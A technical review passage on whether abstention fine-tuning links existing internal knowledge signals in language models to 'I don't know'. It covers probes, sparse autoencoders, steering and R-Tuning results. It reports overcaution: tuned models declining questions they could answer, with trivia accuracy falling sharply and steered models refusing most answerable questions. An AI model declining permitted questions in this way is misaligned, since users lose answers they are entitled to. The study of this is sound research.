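# Internal knowledge signals in language models and whether abstention training reuses them

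## The reuse hypothesis and its rivals

In work on large language models, abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. Developers value it as a remedy for hallucination, the fluent invention of facts. One way to teach it is abstention fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples where it declines the questions it cannot answer and answers the rest.

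How this training changes the model internally is less clear. Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it already carries readable internal signals of whether it recognizes a person or a film and whether it is likely to answer correctly. The reuse hypothesis holds that abstention fine-tuning mainly links these existing signals to the output "I don't know". On rival accounts, the training makes the model decline more questions of every kind, or it builds a new detector, perhaps from superficial features of the training questions. These accounts predict different behavior on new subjects. Abstention taught on geography should carry over to film if the model's "I don't know" depends on a general signal of ignorance, but not if it depends on the wording of the geography questions.

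### One real athlete and one invented

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) uses pairs of questions such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player, but Brown does not exist.

A base model, pre-trained only to predict the next piece of text, treats both questions as text to continue. A date is a likely continuation in either case, so the model tends to give a correct one for James and a made-up one for Brown. Giving the model permission to decline in the prompt helps little. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this with three pre-trained LLaMA-type models in *R-Tuning*, the models declined between 2.0% and 7.3% of questions about made-up things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo.

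Chat models are further trained to follow instructions, often with some examples of declining to answer. The chat version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, declines the question about Wilson Brown, but it is far from consistent. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked the small 2B version 400 questions about unknown entities, and it abstained on 33.0% of them.

An abstention-tuned model declines far more often. After fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues, the same three LLaMA-type models declined 95.7% to 99.2% of the questions about made-up things. All of these models should give James's date of birth, but the abstention-tuned one may decline that question too. Declining a question that the model would have answered correctly is called false abstention, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*,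 An and Xu (2025) applied the 2023 recipe to the chat model Llama 3 8B, and the model's accuracy on trivia unlike its training questions fell from 68.4% to 26.3%.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers look for the signals in the residual stream, which consists of a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer in turn reads from these vectors and adds to them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 entries. Whatever early layers compute about the name "Wilson Brown" reaches later layers through these vectors.

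A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, take the vector x at the last token of a question, before the model has generated anything, and fit

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The probe predicts whether the model answers the question correctly, and it does not change the model. A good fit shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses it.

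A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where most of the coefficients are zero. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Training an SAE requires no labels for "known" and "unknown", so researchers search the dictionary after training for latents that are active on, for example, unfamiliar names.

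Steering changes x instead of only reading it. The researcher picks a direction d and a strength α, replaces x with x + αd while the model runs, and records whether the output changes. Che and Li point out that α can push a feature far outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs, which may trigger computations that the model does not otherwise perform.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the desired outputs for a set of example inputs more probable, token by token. It does not specify how the model should compute those outputs internally, and the reuse hypothesis is a claim about how the model computes them.

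### How a model learns to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2023) is the historical starting point, and much later work keeps its outline. It first asks the model every training question and compares each reply with the reference answer. Questions the model answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. A typical question, from ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, asks which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of.

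The method then rewrites the training data. In the main version, each example keeps the question's correct answer and adds a follow-up asking whether the model is sure that it answered from its own knowledge. The example ends with "I am sure" if the question is in the certain set and "I am unsure" otherwise. The model is then fine-tuned on these examples in the ordinary way, with the loss computed on the answer and the statement of certainty but not on the question. At test time, the model answers the question, then receives the follow-up and completes the words "I am".

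A variant replaces the answer to each question in the uncertain set with an expression of ignorance. When asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, a model tuned this way said it did not know, while a model with conventional fine-tuning answered "Music" (the right answer is physics). The tuned model still correctly answered that Lion Air is headquartered in Jakarta.

In the version where the statement of certainty comes after the answer, the model can draw on the answer it has just written. In the replacement version, the opening words of the reply commit the model to answering or declining, so whatever drives that choice has to be available by the end of the question. Replacement is the cleaner test of the reuse hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns signals that are present before the model starts to answer.

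Replacement did produce sensible choices about which questions to answer. The tuned LLaMA-13B answered 44.0% of the ParaRel test questions from its training domains and got 87.1% of those right. Before tuning, the model had been right on 78.5% of the questions it later chose to answer, against 41.5% of the whole test set. These two figures would have been about equal if the tuned model had declined at random, so its choices do track what the original model knew. It remains unclear whether tuning reused an existing signal of that knowledge, because the test questions came from the same domains as the training questions, and a new detector learned from regularities in ParaRel could have produced the same result.

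The labels leave room for such a detector. Correctness is an imperfect stand-in for knowledge, and An and colleagues name lucky guesses and failures of formatting as two sources of error. Zhang and colleagues also tried a split that needs no reference answers. They asked each question ten times, computed the entropy of the replies,

u = −Σ p(answer) · ln p(answer),

and treated the half of the questions with the most scattered replies as uncertain. That brings the label nearer to the model's own state, although a model can be consistently wrong. The certain and uncertain sets may also differ in how they read. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the average perplexity of the questions (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) was 22.1 in LLaMA-13B's certain set and 81.4 in its uncertain set. A model could get some way on MMLU by declining whatever looks odd. On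 several other datasets the gap was small, and on a few it ran the other way.

### Recognizing, knowing and being answerable

"Knowing" covers several things that researchers can measure separately. One is recognition, in which the model's state at the end of a familiar name, such as "LeBron James", differs from its state at the end of an unfamiliar one. Ferrando and colleagues use a recall test to sort entities into known and unknown. They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the cases in between. An entity-recognition signal is an internal quantity that tracks the difference between known and unknown entities.

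An answer-confidence signal concerns the particular question, so it can easily differ from a recognition signal. A model may be able to give James's date of birth but not the name of the person who taught him to read, yet recognition alone would favour answering both questions. Recognition can also wrongly favour abstaining when a question about an obscure person asks for the one fact the model holds about them.

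Answerability is a property of the question and doesn't depend on who is asked. For example, "List the reason why mice can catch cats?", from a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, has no correct answer. In a milder example from Itai and colleagues, a question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* is ambiguous until the questioner adds "2006".

The invented athlete Wilson Brown does not separate these cases, because the model does not recognize him, it holds no birth date for him, and no birth date exists. A real but obscure person separates them better. Blaine Willenborg was born in Miami, but when the researchers asked where he was born, their tuned LLaMA model replied "It is not known." That is a fair report of the model's own knowledge but a false statement about the world. The confusion comes from the training data, where the stock phrases that Zhang and colleagues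 put in place of answers include "There is no right answer" and "There is no scientific evidence" alongside "I'm not sure". This kind of training teaches the model to use the language of unanswerable questions for questions that were merely too hard for it, and does not teach it to distinguish the two.

Dates create a similar confound. Researchers can easily collect unknown questions by asking about events after the model's training data ends. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) criticizes such sets for treating "after the cutoff" and "unknown to the model" as the same thing, and adds a category of obscure facts from before the cutoff, which the model probably saw in training but probably cannot recall. It also notes that few probing studies check what could be predicted from the prompt alone. Without that check, a probe may just be detecting the year in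 the question.

Inside the model, abstaining for lack of knowledge may not be wholly separate from safety refusal, which is declining a request because it is harmful or against policy. Itai and colleagues computed one direction for ambiguous questions, one for missing knowledge and one for harmful requests. For missing knowledge, they used pairs such as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the author of the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. Steering along one direction also changed abstention of the other kinds, and they infer that the directions share a component. Some of what looks like a knowledge signal in a steering experiment could therefore be a general disposition to decline.

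### Link, threshold and detector

A small formal model, this text's own illustration and not a result from the literature, keeps the accounts apart. Let h be the residual-stream vector at the end of the question and w the direction that the decision to decline depends on. The signal is s = w·h, high when the model lacks the knowledge, and

P(decline) = sigmoid(a·s + b).

Here a is the strength of the link between the signal and declining, and b is a general readiness to decline whatever the signal. A higher b lowers the signal threshold for declining. The length of w stays fixed because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling a, so only the direction of w counts as the detector.

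Suppose that s = −2 for known cases such as James and s = +2 for unknown ones such as Brown.

| | a | b | Declines when known | Declines when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before abstention training | 0.5 | −4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Stronger link | 2 | 0 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Lower threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 88% |

Before training, the signal separates the two cases perfectly but hardly affects behaviour. The stronger link turns the same signal into near-perfect abstention, though the example also changes b. With a = 2 and b still at −4, the model would decline only half of the unknown questions. Raising a to 4 would increase that to 98.2% without any change in b. Real training probably shifts both, so in practice reuse means that a good part of the improvement comes from a.

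Lowering the threshold doesn't change the link, but it widens the gap between how often the model declines unknown and known questions from 4 percentage points to 38. Comparing only those percentages could therefore give the false impression that training made the model better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Odds are a better guide because lowering the threshold doesn't change their ratio. In this model, the odds of declining are e^(4a) times as high for an unknown question as for a known one, which is 7.4 times both before training and with the lower threshold, and about 3,000 times with the stronger link. Computing this ratio requires both known and unknown questions. The 95.7% to 99.2% that Zhang and colleagues report on made-up things therefore cannot show whether training strengthened the link or lowered the threshold, since no question in that benchmark has an answer.

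Training can also change the detector. If the unknown names in a training set mostly have unusual spellings, a direction that responds to spelling would score −2 on known names and +2 on unknown ones, just as a real knowledge signal would. With a = 2 and b = 0, the model would still decline 1.8% of questions about known names and 98.2% of questions about unknown ones. Outside the training set, however, a celebrity with an unusual name scores +2, and the model declines almost every question about someone it knows well. Wilson Brown, an unknown person with an ordinary name, scores −2, and the model makes up a date of birth for him.

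*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that abstain on logic problems because the list of possible answers contains "Unknown", and finds that instruction tuning amplifies the effect. Widely varying the randomness of the model's sampling changed the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points. The paper traces the effect to an override in the later layers, but does not claim that every such abstention hides a correct answer. Because it studies instruction tuning rather than abstention fine-tuning, it shows only that training can tie abstention to a format.

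A new detector may reflect a deeper change in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on uncertainty ranked their answers better than conventionally tuned models whose confidence came from repeated sampling. They speculate that learning to predict uncertainty embeds information about confidence in the hidden states. If they are right, training improves the signal as well as its connection to the output. Fine-tuning can also damage the signal, because it changes h along with everything else. *SEAT* (2025) starts from a chat version of Llama 3 8B that internally separates familiar facts from fictitious ones and often abstains on the latter. After conventional fine-tuning on new facts, the model answers assertively where it used to abstain. *SEAT* hypothesises that the training displaces the activations that abstention depends on.

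The three changes would have different effects in a domain that the training didn't cover. With a stronger link, abstention works wherever the original signal works and inherits its errors, so if the model wrongly registers a film as familiar, it confidently invents an answer. With a lower threshold, the model declines more often in every domain, even on questions it knows the answer to, and is no better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. A detector built on surface cues works only to the extent that those cues carry over to the new domain.

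Behaviour alone may still not distinguish these explanations. In a domain where the signal is poorer, with s = 0 for known questions and s = +1 for unknown ones, the model with the stronger link declines 50% and 88% of them respectively, the same rates that the lower threshold produced. A collapse like the one An and Xu measured on trivia could therefore come from a lower threshold or a weaker signal. A threshold can be reset, but a weak signal cannot support good abstention however strong the link is. Identifying the cause requires measuring s inside the model in the new domain.

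### What the hypothesis has to establish

Che and Li distinguish four claims that people often conflate when they interpret an internal feature: that it tracks a concept (association), that editing it changes a behaviour (control), that its ordinary values are enough to reproduce the behaviour (sufficiency), and that the model's own computation depends on it (use). The reuse hypothesis requires all four to some degree, and adds claims about training and about new domains. Each claim in this sequence can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

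1. The signal exists before abstention training. A probe or a latent has to separate known from unknown cases in the model as it was, and do better than a classifier that sees only the wording of the question.

2. The signal can influence declining. This does not follow from its existence. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates fake entities from real ones without error from the fifth layer onward, and steering along it barely changes whether the model declines.

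3. The model uses the signal at natural values. Successful steering is weak evidence here, as the formal model makes plain. Push s to +16, eight times its ordinary value for an unknown name, and even the untrained model with a = 0.5 and b = −4 declines 98.2% of the time. The stricter test is to copy a feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that does not (installation), or the reverse (removal), and see how much of the ordinary difference in declining goes with it.

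4. Training strengthens the link. In the terms of the model, a rises while the direction w stays roughly where it was. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism, on the ground that latents from an SAE trained on the base model change declining in the chat model. Their experiment demonstrates that the chat model responds to those directions. Showing that training made the response stronger takes the same measurement before and after.

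5. Behaviour follows the signal into new domains. Where the signal still separates known from unknown, trained abstention should succeed without further examples. Where the signal fails, abstention should fail on the same questions, and a model that abstained well there anyway would count against reuse, because something other than the old signal would have to be doing the work.

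## What probes can read before the model answers

The reuse hypothesis requires a signal that exists before abstention training, and much of the evidence for one comes from linear probes. These probes often work well on questions like those used to fit them, but their accuracy on other questions varies widely. Some of that accuracy may come from properties of the question rather than from the model's knowledge.

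### Building a probe

The choice of token determines what information a probe can use. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the vector at the end of a name reflects the name and the text before it, but not the rest of the question. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) isolates the entity by giving the model only a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and taking the vector at the last token of the name. A probe for a particular question needs a later token. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the question. For chat models, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) takes its vectors from the fixed template tokens between the user's message and the reply.

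A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared layers on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, and left those questions out of their later tests. Otherwise, the best of many candidate layers would look good partly by luck. Probes on early layers predicted success poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

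Each question also needs a label. Generating one answer and checking it, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do, takes the least compute, but one answer can be right by luck. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gets a graded label by generating 20 answers per question and recording the share that are correct. A model can still score well on some questions by guessing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a model that picks integers at random gets right about 75% of the time. To label whole entities, Gottesman and Geva ask the model roughly five questions about each entity's attributes, such as where Napoleon was born, and use the share it gets right.

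Logistic regression is one way to fit the probe. A simpler way is to average the vectors of the correctly answered questions (μ₁) and of the wrongly answered ones (μ₀), and to score a new vector h by where it falls along the line between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

This difference-of-means direction has less room to fit quirks of the training questions than a classifier that adjusts every weight separately.

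The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen known case above a randomly chosen unknown one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, but a system that declines questions also needs a threshold. The ranking can still work in a new domain when the threshold doesn't. In Ministral 8B, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to trivia ranked questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.840. But with the trivia threshold, its accuracy on those questions was 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and threshold fitted to the city questions.

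A probe's high AUROC means little unless simpler predictors score lower. One such predictor uses only entity popularity, measured for example by Wikipedia page views. Another is a classifier given only the text, represented by its length, its word frequencies or an embedding (a vector summary produced by a separate model). The model's own output provides two more, the probability of the words it generates and the confidence it states when asked. Output probability is a demanding baseline for a pre-answer probe because it is available only after the model has written an answer.

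### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave their language models an extra output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They trained it on TriviaQA, with labels from 30 sampled answers per question. Their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, which it had not been trained on in this way, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853, so the model had learned only part of what it could about its own success from trivia alone. Because the training adjusted the entire model along with the new output, it may have created some of the signal it measured, an ambiguity that a probe on a frozen model avoids.

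According to Lavi and colleagues, Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic regression in 2023 on last-layer vectors to predict whether a question about a supplied passage was answerable. The classifier worked on the dataset its training questions came from but generalized inconsistently to others.

Gottesman and Geva then showed that a probe can predict much of how well a model will answer questions about an entity from the entity's name alone. Their probe, KEEN, averages the name's vectors from three layers about three quarters of the way through the network and predicts the share of questions the model will answer correctly. On entities the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the results at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. The six include GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, which are base models with no training to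 follow instructions or to abstain. This is the most useful part of the result for the reuse hypothesis because it shows that at least an entity-level signal exists before any such training.

Raw page views are a weak baseline, though. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of popularity instead, it predicted the factual accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies almost as well as KEEN did (a correlation of 0.65 against 0.66). KEEN did better in their other comparisons. But KEEN gives every question about an entity the same score, so it cannot show that a model can answer where Napoleon was born but not which military academy he attended.

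### Predicting whether a particular answer will be right

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the answer-confidence signal on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted one difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. In the Llama 3.3 70B results, the wording column comes from a classifier trained on the same trivia questions but given only an embedding of the text.

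| Test questions | Probe AUROC | Wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

A more flexible classifier using wording alone beat the probe on TriviaQA in all six models, reaching 0.853 for this model. The TriviaQA results alone therefore don't show that the probe adds anything. The evidence for an internal signal comes from transfer to other kinds of questions. On cities, the flexible wording classifier fell to 0.608, while the probe reached 0.880. The probe beat both baselines on birth years and cities in all six models, although the wording classifier was ahead on Olympic medals for Qwen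 2.5 7B.

The drop to 0.499 on GSM8K is the largest in the study, and more trivia examples did not help. However, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their probe reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics, against 0.64 for word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. Information about success in mathematics is therefore present, but apparently not along the direction that predicts success at trivia. Even within factual questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions fitted separately to their smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Abstention training may have no single answer-confidence signal to connect to, or such a signal may exist but be poorly located by narrow datasets.

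A probe also cannot detect work the model has not done yet. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied how long GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering mathematics problems. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, which suggests that some of the information had become harder to read linearly.

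On programming tasks, probes sometimes do only slightly better than a baseline that uses word frequencies. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 and the baseline's was 0.86. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the baseline did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But length was the weakest baseline in most of the programming tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, so a probe that beats it may still mainly recognize the type of task.

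Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also looked at where abstentions fall along their direction. Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer in a fixed format. These questions clustered at the low end of the scale, below the questions that the models answered wrongly, as one would expect if a model declines when its confidence is very low. But the researchers counted "I don't know" as incorrect when they fitted the direction, which may have helped push these questions towards the low end.

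### Answerable from the passage

Lavi and colleagues studied questions about a supplied passage, calling a question "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the necessary information. They used chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B and sampled 4,000 questions, half unanswerable, from each of four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions use passages from Wikipedia, RepLiQA uses documents that are not on the web, and MuSiQue contains questions that require several facts.

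Their method starts with a difference of means for every layer and template position. They then add each candidate direction to the model's vectors on separate validation questions. The prompt tells the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage doesn't contain the answer, so they measure how much each direction raises the probability of "un", the first token of that word. The direction that raises it most becomes the probe. This step excludes directions that an ordinary probe could pick up because they separate the training questions, even though they have no effect on abstaining.

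The direction detects an average of 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma on the dataset used to find it. A logistic regression like Slobodkin's detects 87.0% and 86.4%. On the other datasets, the detection rate falls by an average of 30.2 percentage points for the regression but only 7.4 for the direction.

These figures overstate how well the direction works because they ignore mistakes on answerable questions. The SQuAD direction in Llama identifies 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but only because it classifies nearly every question as unanswerable. Its macro-averaged F1, a score out of 100 that weighs both kinds of question equally, is only 48.6. Averaged over all twelve transfers between datasets in Llama, F1 falls from 83.7 to 69.0 for the direction and from 86.5 to 65.9 for the regression. The direction still generalizes better, but by a much smaller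 margin.

Training on MuSiQue produces the largest drop. In Llama, the regression fitted to MuSiQue catches 85.6% of unanswerable questions on MuSiQue but only 11.4% on SQuAD, and the direction falls from 77.8% to 18.5%. Most of the direction's loss comes from its threshold. When Lavi and colleagues reset the MuSiQue direction's threshold using labelled SQuAD examples, it caught 78.1% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, and its F1 of 82.5 almost matched that of SQuAD's own direction (82.7). Across the twelve transfers in Llama, resetting the threshold raises the direction's average F1 from 69.0 to 81.8. They did not reset the regression's threshold, so the regression may also rank unfamiliar questions better than its scores suggest. Even if abstention training links refusals to a general answerability signal, the model could still refuse far too often or too rarely in a new domain.

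The same directions also work to some extent on questions without a passage. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones, F1 is between 71.3 and 78.7 after a threshold reset. On CREPE, a set of questions that rest on false assumptions, it is only 59.1 to 61.9. Lavi and colleagues manually checked 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions and judged 26 of the labels to be wrong, so some of the errors on those datasets come from the data.

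In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) obtained less consistent results with the chat version of Gemma 2. They searched for single SAE latents that predict answerability on 2,000 SQuAD questions and compared them with ordinary probes fitted to the same questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9. Five rewordings of the prompt made little difference to either.

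Accuracy varied across new kinds of question. Both the ordinary probe and the latents detected when an equation contained an undefined variable, at least in the later of the two layers tested. Some of the best latents also worked on questions about the age of a celebrity or an invented person, where the ordinary probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes/no questions from BoolQ. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy, but searching on SQuAD often missed the latents that worked elsewhere. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Ordinary probes fitted to different random samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly.

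Part of this variation may again come from thresholds, because Heindrich and colleagues fitted each latent's scale and offset on the training dataset and then applied them elsewhere. A simpler possible explanation for the failure on celebrities is that the probe detects whether a passage contains the answer, and there is no obvious reason this should track whether the model has heard of Gerard Butler. Abstention training on unanswerable passages might therefore leave a model as likely as before to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown.

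### Self-knowledge or a good proxy

A probe that predicts success well and beats every baseline in its study may still be measuring something other than the model's knowledge. Fame is the most obvious candidate, since models usually answer more accurately about people whom many texts mention. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the correct answers with the highest scores for Mistral 7B were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction behind these scores could represent confidence, but a direction representing fame would also rank those two answers highest.

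A probe can also use the type of entity as a proxy for knowledge. Gottesman and Geva translated the vectors KEEN uses into scores for words in the model's vocabulary and found that words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised KEEN's prediction for Pythia 12B. That model does know more than average about a sample of politicians and football clubs, so a probe can gain accuracy by recognizing the category without detecting what the model knows about the particular entity.

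Spelling can mislead a probe when researchers invent the unknown cases. Heindrich and colleagues invented unknown people by randomly combining common North American first and last names, and took known people from a list of popular actors. A probe fitted to this set could learn to label common names as unknown, the reverse of the spelling rule described earlier.

Some problems are also harder than others for everyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Their probes predicted these human ratings better than they predicted the models' own success rates, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rates. A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly could therefore partly succeed by detecting how hard the problem is in general. For GPT-OSS-20B,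 however, the probe predicted failure more accurately than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning, so general difficulty does not explain everything the probe detects.

The cleanest control is to give different models the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two models of the same size and architecture but different pre-training data. They selected 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly and 826 that only model B did. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's. The questions' wording and the real-world fame of their subjects cannot explain this pattern, because both models saw the same questions. But the difference is only about six percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured on these questions was common to both models.

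Kadavath and colleagues also trained two models, A and B, to predict their own and each other's successes. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's results equally well (0.863 each). If the models relied mainly on privileged access to their own knowledge, A should have predicted its own results better than B did.

Another control adds relevant text to the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. The subject was no more famous than before, so P(IK) must respond to more than fame. But it could be responding to the presence of relevant text, which is not quite the same as knowing the answer.

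Researchers can also subtract a suspected confound. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes regressing each of the vector's 2,560 entries on the number of tokens in the prompt and keeping only the part that length does not linearly explain. The same approach could remove the logarithm of popularity, but it works only for confounds that researchers have measured, and it removes only their linear part.

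Transfer across entity types is good evidence against the objection about spelling and wording, because a rule about the names of cities is unlikely to help with the birth years of politicians. Ferrando and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SAE latents. Transfer does not address the objection about fame, since cities, films and athletes can all be famous. A sharper test would compare two questions about the same person, one that the model can answer and one that it can't.

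The reuse hypothesis could hold even if the signal only tracks how famous the subject of a question is. Abstention training might link that existing signal to "I don't know" without building a new one, although the resulting model would make the same mistakes as one that relies on recognition alone. The difference between self-knowledge and a proxy such as fame therefore matters more for how well the trained behavior generalizes than for whether training reused an existing signal.

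### Readable but not acted on

Models often answer questions that a probe can identify as unanswerable. In tests by Lavi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B abstained on 30.1% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions under a plain prompt, and on 57.3% when told to abstain where necessary. Their probe, a direction in the model's activations, identified 80.3% of them. The gap was wider on RepLiQA, where the corresponding rates were 15.4%, 41.9% and 96.1%. Gottesman and Geva likewise found entities for which fine-tuning halved a model's accuracy while the KEEN probe's score hardly changed.

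An informal study posted on an online forum makes the strongest claim of this kind, that a model's representation of answerability and its abstaining behavior are largely separate. It tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The author saved the vector at the last token of the prompt at each of the 32 layers and fitted a logistic regression to each layer's vectors. By layer 15, the probe told answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. A probe for correct abstention reached at most 74.1%.

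The author also placed every question on a difference-of-means axis for answerability, where lower values mean "more unanswerable". If the model declined whenever this signal was strong enough, the unanswerable questions it declined should have the lowest values. They averaged −1.47, while those it answered averaged −1.82. The difference is small compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.05), but it is the opposite of what a simple threshold on this axis would produce. The model's refusals did not track whether questions were answerable either, since it declined 641 of the answerable questions, or 27%, slightly more than its rate for the unanswerable ones.

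That last figure can also be read less dramatically. Many of the answerable questions are trivia that an 8B model may not know, so "I don't know" can be the right response. Many of the unanswerable ones ask for opinion or speculation, which a model can reasonably discuss instead of declining. The model's abstentions could therefore follow its confidence in its own knowledge and still look unrelated to answerability. The study separates abstention from answerability, but it didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether abstention depends on what the model knows.

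The study also covers only one model and one dataset. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, labeled replies as abstentions or not, with a manual check of only 15 examples. The lack of a wording baseline is serious because the answerable questions came from existing benchmarks and the unanswerable ones from a separate collection, so a classifier that saw only the text might also have come close to 97.4%. The author also notes that the study is correlational and did not try to change the model's vectors.

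Lavi and colleagues did make such changes and got a different result. Adding their direction at the highest strength they tried raised abstention on unanswerable questions to an average of 96.8%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered abstention to 19.4%. An answerability direction can evidently control abstention, at least if researchers select it for that purpose. But the same addition also made the models decline 95.2% of answerable questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much the models rely on the direction at its natural values.

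## Sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without labels, so a latent that separates familiar from unfamiliar names is better evidence that the model itself represents the difference than a probe fitted to detect it. Ferrando and colleagues found such latents in the base version of Gemma 2 and used them to change how often the chat version declines to answer. Researchers at Anthropic later traced a related circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there declining appears to be the default, and recognizing a name switches it off.

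### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They had the base model complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the completions with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

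The recall test that sorts entities into known and unknown leaves out those with exactly one correct attribute. This is sensible because a model can often guess a film's genre or a city's country, but it also removes borderline cases that a deployed model has to handle. The rule is also stricter for some entity types than others. A film has six attributes and a player only three, so a film has more chances to reach the required two correct answers by luck. The researchers accept some mislabeling because they needed only a reasonable separation.

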